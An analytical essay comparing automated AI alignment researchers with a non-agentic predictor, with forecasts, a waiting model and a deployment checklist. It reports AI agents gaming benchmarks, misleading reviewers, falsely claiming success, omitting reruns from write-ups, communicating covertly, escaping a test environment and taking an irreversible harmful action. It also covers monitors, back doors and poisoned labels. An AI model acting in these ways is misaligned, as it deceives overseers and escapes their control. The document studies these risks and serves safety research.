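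AI laboratories expect to automate much of their research soon. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) reports that OpenAI predicts AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that reasoning models can already carry out research projects, and he calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

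### Repairing known failures

The best evidence for using automated alignment researchers comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows program. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks.

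For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, an agent read a shared literature survey and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper describing a new training method. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.

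The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior that the method closed. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the program combined their scores with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%, and a method that made no progress on one would score zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

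For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and to most of the simulated conversations in which an AI auditor tried to provoke the failure. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimize, the improvement did not generalize.

For the human comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, which the researchers then implemented. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but the comparison favored the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the highest from about 150 methods. If all 150 methods were equally good, chance would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above their true value.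 Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its methods. Some runs involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cheating, so it may have missed some of the same things they did. According to the study, the agents were also not trying hard to avoid detection.

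One experiment closely resembled a real step of the rival plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, that early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its data, so the 65% is probably somewhat inflated. The early version had also received some alignment training before the experiment.

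All of this required existing benchmarks. The study acknowledges that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is new or rare, and that some failures may only appear over days of work, in which case trying 150 methods would take too long. It proposes two kinds of forecaster to help, both close to the predictor's intended use. One would predict a new model's likely failures from its training setup and the failures of earlier generations. The other would predict whether a method will work before anybody runs it.

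### How honest agents could mislead their developers

Bowkis and colleagues give a five-premise argument that using agents to automate alignment research could fail even if none of them is scheming.

The first is that a safety assessment depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a test result implies about an agent's behavior in situations too dangerous to test. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same weakness.

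Second, agents that learn such tasks from human feedback will make mistakes that people do not notice. Current models already make many mistakes on hard tasks, though people can still catch most of them. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time, according to figures Bowkis and colleagues cite.

Third, these mistakes will be harder to find than those in human research. Training agents for human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents will produce more research than people can read carefully, and some of it may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

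Training for approval can increase the share of mistakes that are hidden without increasing their number. Suppose a body of research contains 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 91 errors and miss 19. If training removed 90 of the obvious errors, reviewers would find 10 and miss 10. Half the errors would now escape review, but the research would be better than before. If training instead removed only 80 obvious errors and disguised 10 others as subtle ones, reviewers would find 11 and still miss 19. Because they found so few, the research would look much more reliable than it was. The third premise therefore depends on training disguising errors as well as removing them, and nobody has measured how often it does so in alignment research.

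The fourth premise concerns the assessment, which can be wrong even if every paper behind it states its uncertainty correctly. Suppose developers start with a 20% probability that an agent is scheming, and ten papers report reassuring results. Each paper relies on an assumption that is 80% likely to be true. If the assumption is true, a scheming agent would be half as likely as an honest one to produce the reassuring result. If the assumption is false, the result is uninformative. If the papers rely on ten separate assumptions, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.15%. If they all rely on the same one, it falls only to 4.8%. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

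Finally, alignment research can't rely on later experiments to expose earlier errors, as most fields do, because one overoptimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous agent before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could address this by training agents on easier tasks and relying on the skill carrying over, or by breaking the hard judgments into parts that people can check. They regard both as open problems. Their paper is an argument about what could happen and contains no experiments. The August study avoids most of the difficulty because it used benchmarks, rather than human opinion, to judge which methods worked. It acknowledges that its results may not extend to research that is harder to supervise.

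### Open-ended research

Two tests from 2026 show how agents perform with less guidance. In the first, run by the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Epoch AI found that Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

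Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Most of the cheating in the August study was of this same kind. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Newer models, which seemed to have memorized the human paper, did better but still fell short of it, so having the right idea was not enough to match it.

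*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers, one of them about the personas that language models adopt. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model fees and a supply of chips to write its own paper. The people who wrote the original papers graded one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

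The agents did all the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but chose one after five hours. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model fees. One also found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave broadly, a result that interested the graders.

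The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. The reviewer built into their setup never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats but kept the same approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it, but they cannot be sure, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate on two bad papers.

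These tests were small, covering one technique and two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, unlike Owen and Bye. But both results fit Bowkis and colleagues' distinction. Agents did well where somebody had defined the score in advance, and badly where they had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing, as much of alignment research requires.

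### The two plans side by side

| | Automated researchers | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the ideas | Mostly agents | People, or a separate idea generator |
| Who runs the experiments | Agents | People, or ordinary code under their control |
| What an untrustworthy system can do | Sabotage code, data, results and conclusions | Give false probabilities |
| Speed | Hundreds of short experiments in two days | Fast answers, but slow experiments |
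| Cost | About $4 an hour in model fees per agent | A large new training run |
| Readiness by late 2026 | In use | Theory, with the first products due in 2027 |

The agents have a large advantage in ideas and experiments. At the August study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, not counting the cost of chips. The study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200.

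A predictor is expensive up front. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he expects training one to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size. But a company that wanted to keep its own agents and add an equally capable predictor would need roughly twice the computing power. The mathematical guarantees also require training from scratch, which costs more than fine-tuning an existing model.

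The best evidence on speed concerns capabilities research. The nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the analysis. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

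Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and the company has said that it "may imminently meet" it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this investigation, interprets the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

If agents are doubling the pace of capability research, an alignment plan that relies on people to run every experiment will fall behind. This is probably the strongest practical argument for automated alignment researchers. It is weaker for the experiments that matter most, since an agent cannot shorten a month-long study of how a model behaves in real workplaces. A good forecast could replace some of those studies, while faster coding would only shorten their setup.

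A predictor's main advantage over a research agent is that it can do less damage if it is untrustworthy. An agent that writes a laboratory's training code can hide a back door in it, whereas a predictor can only influence people's decisions. Its developers can also compare its answers with results it had no part in producing. This advantage shrinks as people rely more on the predictor's answers, and a laboratory that built whatever it approved would give it nearly as much influence as an agent has.

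### Which problems a predictor escapes

The Scientist AI's training is meant to prevent sabotage, which Bowkis and colleagues leave out. Whether a predictor helps with the errors they do discuss has to be judged case by case.

The predictor's greatest advantage over automated alignment researchers is that it isn't rewarded for convincing human reviewers, so its training shouldn't favor mistakes that reviewers miss. However, the pressure returns when developers search for designs that the predictor rates as safe, because the search favors designs that it wrongly rates as safe.

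The predictor could also help to combine evidence. An exact Bayesian posterior would account for the assumption that the ten papers share, and the probability it assigned to the agent scheming, given all ten papers, would be the safety assessment that the developers need. A trained network might not account for the shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well AI systems predict sets of correlated events, and developers could run the same test on a predictor. Suppose it assigns each of ten related findings an 80% chance of being true. If it also assigns an 11% chance to all ten being true together, it is treating them as independent. If the findings all depend on one doubtful assumption and little else, the probability that all ten are true should be close to 80%.

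Measuring the right thing is as hard for a predictor as for an agent. Bowkis and colleagues consider training a system to predict the results of honesty tests in the hope that it learns to recognize honesty. They object that the system would learn only how models behave in those tests, so it would be no better than the tests. The Scientist AI would treat "the agent is honest" as a hidden fact behind the test results, but this helps only if the network does not learn to treat that phrase as meaning "the agent passes honesty tests".

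Any neural network can make strange mistakes, and a bare probability gives reviewers less to examine than a research paper does. The Scientist AI's intermediate statements would help, since people could read the reasons behind an answer. They would help less if the best argument about a superintelligent agent used concepts that nobody understands. Both plans also lack safe feedback to the same degree, because people who deploy an unsafe agent on the basis of a predictor's wrong answer would learn of the mistake as late as if they had relied on an automated researcher's report.

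### Whether to wait for a predictor

Bengio objects to the rival plan because of the danger of back doors, which grows as AI systems write code too complicated for people to read in full. He told 80,000 Hours that AI research by AI should be very high on the policy agenda, and that any AI doing such research needs to be honest. Monitoring does not fully answer the objection if the monitor is another copy of the same untrusted model. His interviewer pointed out that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor itself, even though the company was monitoring Mythos because it did not fully trust it.

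One reply is that agents already exist, while nobody has built a predictor on the scale of the leading models. LawZero's next experiments involve training models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuning larger ones. If OpenAI's forecast is right, AI may be able to do all of the company's research before anybody has trained a full Scientist AI. A laboratory that waited for one could lose its lead to a competitor that didn't wait, and the risk from agents would remain.

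The interviewer gave a more general version of this reply, arguing that if patching current systems can cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it is worth four times as much as a perfect method that removes the last 10 points. Bengio answered that the two efforts are compatible and that his costs a small fraction of what companies spend. He also doubts that patches will keep working as models become more capable.

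The predictor's value depends on how much risk the patches leave and whether it is ready in time. Suppose it would remove nine-tenths of the remaining risk but has only a one-in-four chance of being ready in time. If patches cut the risk to 10%, the predictor would lower it by about 2 more percentage points on average. If they cut it only to 40%, the predictor would lower it by 9. Either reduction would justify a research program that is cheap by the industry's standards, but not stopping work on agents that people are using now, including work on how to monitor them.

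Bengio wants an "anytime answer", his term for a series of versions that each offer some protection before the full system is ready. The first could be a rough predictor that serves as an extra monitor, even though it does not meet the conditions of the safety theorem. Even if it were less capable than the agents it monitored, it would have learned differently, which could make its mistakes less like theirs.

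### Agents that propose and a predictor that judges

The plans can also work together. Agents would propose alignment methods and write the code, the predictor would estimate which methods are likely to work and what harm they might do, and people would decide which ones to test. The results would go into the data for the next predictor.

This division would help most where experiments are slow. If each of the 150 methods in the August study had needed a week of testing, trying them one at a time would have taken nearly three years. A predictor that picked the most promising tenth would cut that to 15 weeks, though it would discard some good methods. Developers could begin without a Scientist AI, because the language models that the August study proposes building on can already compare research ideas better than chance. Using these models as predictors would save time, but developers would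 have no particular reason to believe they are honest.

A predictor might also help with the failure that Kirgis and colleagues observed, in which agents given long lists of criticisms treated the fatal and trivial ones alike. For each criticism, a scaffold could ask the predictor how likely the paper's main conclusion would be to hold if that criticism were correct. A criticism that lowered the probability from 70% to 10% would be a reason to start again, whereas one that lowered it to 68% could wait. Somebody would have to make the agents act on these estimates, because the agents in the study ignored explicit instructions as well as reviews.

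This arrangement risks teaching untrusted agents what the predictor gets wrong. Developers could hide its scores from the agents, so that they get no feedback on which tricks succeed, but this would probably make them less productive. When the August study stopped its agents from seeing one another's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although each figure comes from a single run. Developers could compromise by showing agents the results of real experiments but not the predictor's estimates.

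Agents could also be useful critics. A laboratory might reward them for finding a design that the predictor rates as safe but that fails in a harmless trial. The predictor's developers would learn where it is weak, but the agents would be trained to be good at fooling it, so the developers would have to keep them away from any real decision.

The two plans are also harder to separate than Bengio's objection suggests, because existing AI models may help build the predictor. The 80,000 Hours interviewer proposed using language models, with some human oversight, to label who said what in the training text and to compile the statements the predictor should treat as verified facts. Bengio replied that this was the plan. But if the labeling model is untrustworthy, it could include false statements among those facts.

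Ordinary mistakes would be easy to find. If 0.1% of 10 million verified statements were false, a random check of 100,000 would find about 100 of them. Deliberate sabotage could be much rarer. If a model planted only ten false statements to hide one kind of danger, the same check would have about a 10% chance of finding even one. Strict contextualization would reduce this risk, as long as no language model decides what counts as measured, computed or proved.

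## When and under what conditions to build agents from the predictor

A laboratory with a trustworthy predictor could keep it as an adviser and guardrail, and put off building an agent from it for years or forever. How long the laboratory should wait depends mainly on how quickly research is making such an agent safer and how dangerous the world is without one.

### Reasons to build an agent

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave defense against a rogue superintelligence as the reason to build agents from the predictor. An agent's main advantage over human defenders would be speed. In the events around the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *AI Safety*. At one minute each, a person would need about 29 working weeks to read them.

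One argument against building agents is that a predictor with human operators may be enough. Research can proceed without agents if people run the experiments that a predictor helps them choose. Much of defense could work the same way, with the predictor estimating where attacks are likely and people repairing the weak points in advance. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, agents broke into real organizations by exploiting basic flaws such as weak passwords, which people can fix without an agent. Even a fast response does not require an agent with open-ended goals, since ordinary code could disconnect a server whenever the predicted chance of an intrusion passed a limit.

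This counterargument is weaker against an attacker that invents new methods. The agents that attacked Hugging Face first escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability in its package-installation service. Defenders with a fixed list of responses might lose to a rogue superintelligence that kept finding such vulnerabilities. But a defensive agent helps only if it is sound, because a flawed one would be a second rogue AI.

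Another reason to build agents is commercial. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies take excessive risks because they do not know how to stay competitive while having strong assurances of safety. A safe agent that was as capable as its rivals would let them do both, and would make it easier for governments to regulate. A predictor alone would change their incentives less, because their customers want agents.

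### A simple model of waiting

Let q(t) be the chance that an agent built after t years has a disastrous flaw, and let h be the yearly chance of disaster in a world without the agent. If a sound agent would end that outside hazard, the chance of avoiding disaster is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t · (1 − q(t))

Waiting one more year improves this chance if

q(t) − q(t + 1) > h · (1 − q(t + 1))

When q is small, the right side is close to the yearly hazard, h. The laboratory should therefore keep waiting as long as another year of research would lower the chance of a flaw by more than h.

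Suppose that an agent built today would have a 20% chance of a disastrous flaw, that research halves this chance every year, and that the outside hazard is 1% a year. Over five years of waiting, the chance of a flaw would fall by 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.6 percentage points in successive years. The fifth year's reduction is smaller than that year's 1% hazard, so the laboratory should build after four years. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

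| Assumptions | Best time to build | Chance of a flaw by then | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | After 4 years | 1.25% | 5.1% |
| The chance of a flaw starts at 40% | After 5 years | 1.25% | 6.1% |
| The outside hazard is 3% a year | After 2 years | 5% | 10.6% |
| The chance of a flaw halves only every 3 years | After 7 years | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The starting chance matters least. Doubling it adds a year of waiting and one percentage point of risk, while tripling the hazard or slowing the research to a third of its pace doubles the total risk. If the chance q falls at a steady rate λ, it drops by about λq a year, so the best time to build is roughly when q equals h/λ. The ratio of the hazard to the pace of learning therefore matters most. A higher hazard and slower learning both raise this ratio, but the first favors building sooner and the second favors building later,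 so a laboratory has to know which it faces.

The model also assumes, optimistically, that a sound agent ends the outside hazard. If the agent had a 5% chance of being flawed and, when sound, removed only a quarter of a 1% yearly hazard, the risk of disaster over 20 years would be about 18% whether or not the laboratory built it. If the predictor and its human operators could already provide most of the defense, the agent would remove even less of the hazard, and building it would increase the overall risk.

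Waiting helps only if people use the time to learn something. Without new tests, q would stay the same and each year would add hazard without any benefit. Nobody has good estimates of q or h, and a laboratory that wants to build has an incentive to choose a low q and a high h. A list of conditions is harder to manipulate, because outsiders can check whether the evidence for each condition exists.

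### A checklist

A laboratory should build agents from the predictor only when all the conditions below are met, because a strong result on one does not make up for a failure on another.

| Condition | Evidence that would satisfy it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor forecasts hidden results well, including rare harms | Thousands of forecasts about unfamiliar agents, with the low probabilities checked separately | Nobody has built a full Scientist AI to test |
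| Its estimates hold up under search | Small measured errors in harmless searches as large as the planned one | No measurements for a Scientist AI |
| Independently built predictors agree | Similar risk estimates from predictors with different developers, data and priors | Only language models are available for comparison |
| The scaffold is safe | A safety case for the whole agent that outside experts have tried to refute | Left to future work |
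| People can stop the agent and undo its actions | Unannounced drills in which operators stop it in time and restore what it changed | Agents have caused harm that nobody could undo |

Developers need a long record of outcomes to check the predictor's forecasts of rare harms. Suppose it assigns a 0.1% probability to each of 3,000 possible mild failures, such as a small agent deleting a file in a test environment. About three will happen if the forecasts are right, but about 30 will happen if the true rate is 1%, and developers will easily notice the difference. The same record would provide almost no evidence about forecasts of one in a million, so developers would still have to rely on theoretical arguments for the rarest disasters.

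A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety case for an agent built on the predictor to future work. It would have to address small risks that add up over many actions and specify a safe default for when the guardrail blocks a step. *AI Safety* describes responses between permitting an action and blocking it, such as adding restrictions, asking for a revised plan or referring the decision to a person.

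The incidents of 2026 show why the last condition calls for drills. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that its agents were communicating without permission, but the tests continued until security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on July 19. In the meantime, OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had used as a message board. This erased their messages, but the agents made a new board out of folder names. Operators also cannot count on an agent to stop itself. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an older Claude model continued after recognizing that its target was probably real, while in another a newer model stopped.

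Some actions cannot be undone. An Australian user asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it removed the person at the front of the list. He immediately told it to reverse this, but it could not restore the reservation.

In the waiting model, a reliable way to stop the agent substantially lowers the risk and shortens the best wait before building. If operators could catch 80% of flaws before those flaws did serious harm, the starting chance of a disastrous flaw would fall from 20% to 4%. The best time to build would then be after two years instead of four, and the total risk would fall from 5.1% to 3.0%. The 80% figure is hard to justify for an agent that hides its flaw until operators can no longer stop it.

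The checklist would delay some sound agents. If a sound agent had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of the five conditions, it would have a 59% chance of meeting all five. With a 1% yearly hazard, holding back the other 41% for a year would add about 0.4 percentage points of risk on average. That is a small increase in risk to accept if the checklist also stops many flawed agents.

### Comparison with company safety policies

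Several leading companies have published policies that tie safeguards to capabilities, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Typically, once a model could seriously help with something like a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing it. The checklist instead starts with how well people can judge the model. A general agent built from a strong predictor would probably exceed every capability threshold, so the thresholds would not help distinguish a sound design from a flawed one.

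Safety cases are a closer match. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that developers could make in a safety case: the system is unable to cause a disaster, outside controls would prevent one, the system would behave well even without those controls, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The case for an agent with few permissions could rest on inability and control. A superintelligent agent could probably get around controls, so its developers would need the other two arguments. The predictor would be the obvious AI adviser, which is why the checklist includes so much evidence from sources other than the predictor.

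### From guardrail to general agent

Developers can move toward agents in stages, checking the conditions again at each one. The first stage is the guardrail, which Bengio says is already a kind of agent because it makes a decision in pursuit of one goal, avoiding dangerous actions. Guardrails can also let developers wait longer before building other agents. If guardrails on other companies' agents cut the outside hazard from 1% to 0.5% a year, the best time to build in the first example would move from four years to five, and the total risk would fall from 5.1% to 3.1%.

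Agents limited to one task could come next. The 2025 paper suggests several ways to limit an agent, including giving it knowledge of only one field, restricting its actions and keeping its plans short. The gym incident suggests that restricting actions is essential. That agent had one small task, but it could call operations that the gym's normal booking page did not offer. Developers should therefore define a limited agent by its permissions as well as its goal. For example, an agent that repairs security flaws in one company's network might be unable to create accounts or contact outsiders.

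General agents would come last. Success with limited agents is weak evidence about general ones, which will meet situations in which no limited agent could act. General agents are also harder to guard. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues required a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards. Bengio later told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail could use less computing power than that system because it specializes in predicting harm. A guardrail may be able to meet both descriptions if the agent works on only one network. But predicting harm from a general agent requires understanding almost everything the agent might do, so specialization would save much less computing power.

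### LawZero's order

LawZero's published plans put the guardrail before the agent. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a tool to attach to existing commercial models. Saine, a LawZero employee, told the outlet that the group might work with companies such as Cohere to build its method into their systems, and perhaps develop a new model of its own. On its research page, LawZero promises a "multi-step pathway" but gives no dates.

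The group's first experiments, on small models and fine-tuned larger ones, are meant to show that its method makes models more honest without making them less capable. But most of the open models the group tried lost points on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A drop in scores would therefore not show that the method had made a model less capable.

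The Canadian and German funding is enough for a demonstration but not for the general agent. Good results are meant to persuade companies or governments to pay for a full-scale model, which Bengio expects to cost billions.

This order has no separate stage in which the predictor spends years on alignment questions before anyone builds an agent. Its record as a guardrail would not satisfy the checklist's first condition, because a guardrail is asked about the next action of an existing agent, not the behavior of a new design. Blocking an action also prevents people from learning whether it would have done harm. If a guardrail blocked 1,000 actions and allowed 99,000, developers could count the harmful actions it had missed but not the harmless ones it had stopped. They could partly fill this gap by running the guardrail in test environments, where it would record its estimates without blocking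 anything.

### Who should decide

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should decide how much risk to accept. Developers are badly placed to decide this alone because they gain from building early while everyone shares the risk, and because competition makes each of them willing to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

Suppose two companies face an outside hazard of 1% a year, and each adds 2 percentage points for the risk that the other will build a flawed agent. According to the model, a 3% hazard means both should build after two years, when each agent has a 5% chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one agent is flawed is then almost 10%. If the companies had agreed to wait four years, that chance would have been 2.5%. Each company's decision was reasonable given what it expected of the other, so better forecasts would not have solved the problem.

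Bengio proposes a coalition of perhaps ten governments, bound by a treaty that each can verify. They would agree to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share its benefits. He has also called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). His 80,000 Hours interviewer objected that governments, unlike companies, have armies, and that the coalition could oppress the rest of the world, one member might seize control, or leaders might turn the technology on their own citizens. Bengio replied that the coalition should start with democracies that commit to a clear mission, and later grow to include the whole world.

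His reply does not fully answer the objection, since a government can abandon a commitment once it has a decisive advantage. But leaving the decision to one company has the same weakness, and fewer people could object. A coalition could also divide the work. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, independent experts would judge whether the evidence showed that the risk was within it, and the developer would supply the evidence but have no vote.

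LawZero says its nonprofit status protects it from market pressure to deploy quickly. That should help while it builds guardrails and small models, but the protection may end when it matters most, because whoever pays billions for the general agent will probably want a say in when to release it.

### Setting the threshold in advance

People judge evidence less fairly when they want a particular answer. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), Bengio admits he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he loved his work and could not face that it might do harm. Researchers who have spent years on an agent will feel similar pressure when it narrowly fails a test.

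Standards can also slip in small steps. Suppose a laboratory will build only if the chance of a disastrous flaw is below 1%, but raises that limit by a fifth whenever a rival releases a new agent. After five releases, the limit would be about 2.5%, although nobody proposed such a large change. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

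The laboratory should write down the limit before the agent exists, so that any later change to it is visible. It should also fix the tests and the size of the planned search in advance, and decide who may change them. Any change should apply only to later agents, so that nobody can change the limit to approve the agent under review.

The acceptable chance of a flaw depends on the hazard, so a laboratory that kept to a fixed limit in a real emergency would wait too long. When the hazard tripled in the waiting model, the acceptable chance rose from 1.25% to 5%. The laboratory could instead commit in advance to a rule, such as building only when the chance of a flaw falls below h/λ, and let outsiders estimate both inputs. The outsiders should leave out any danger that rivals could remove by agreeing to wait, and treat that danger as a reason to seek such an agreement.
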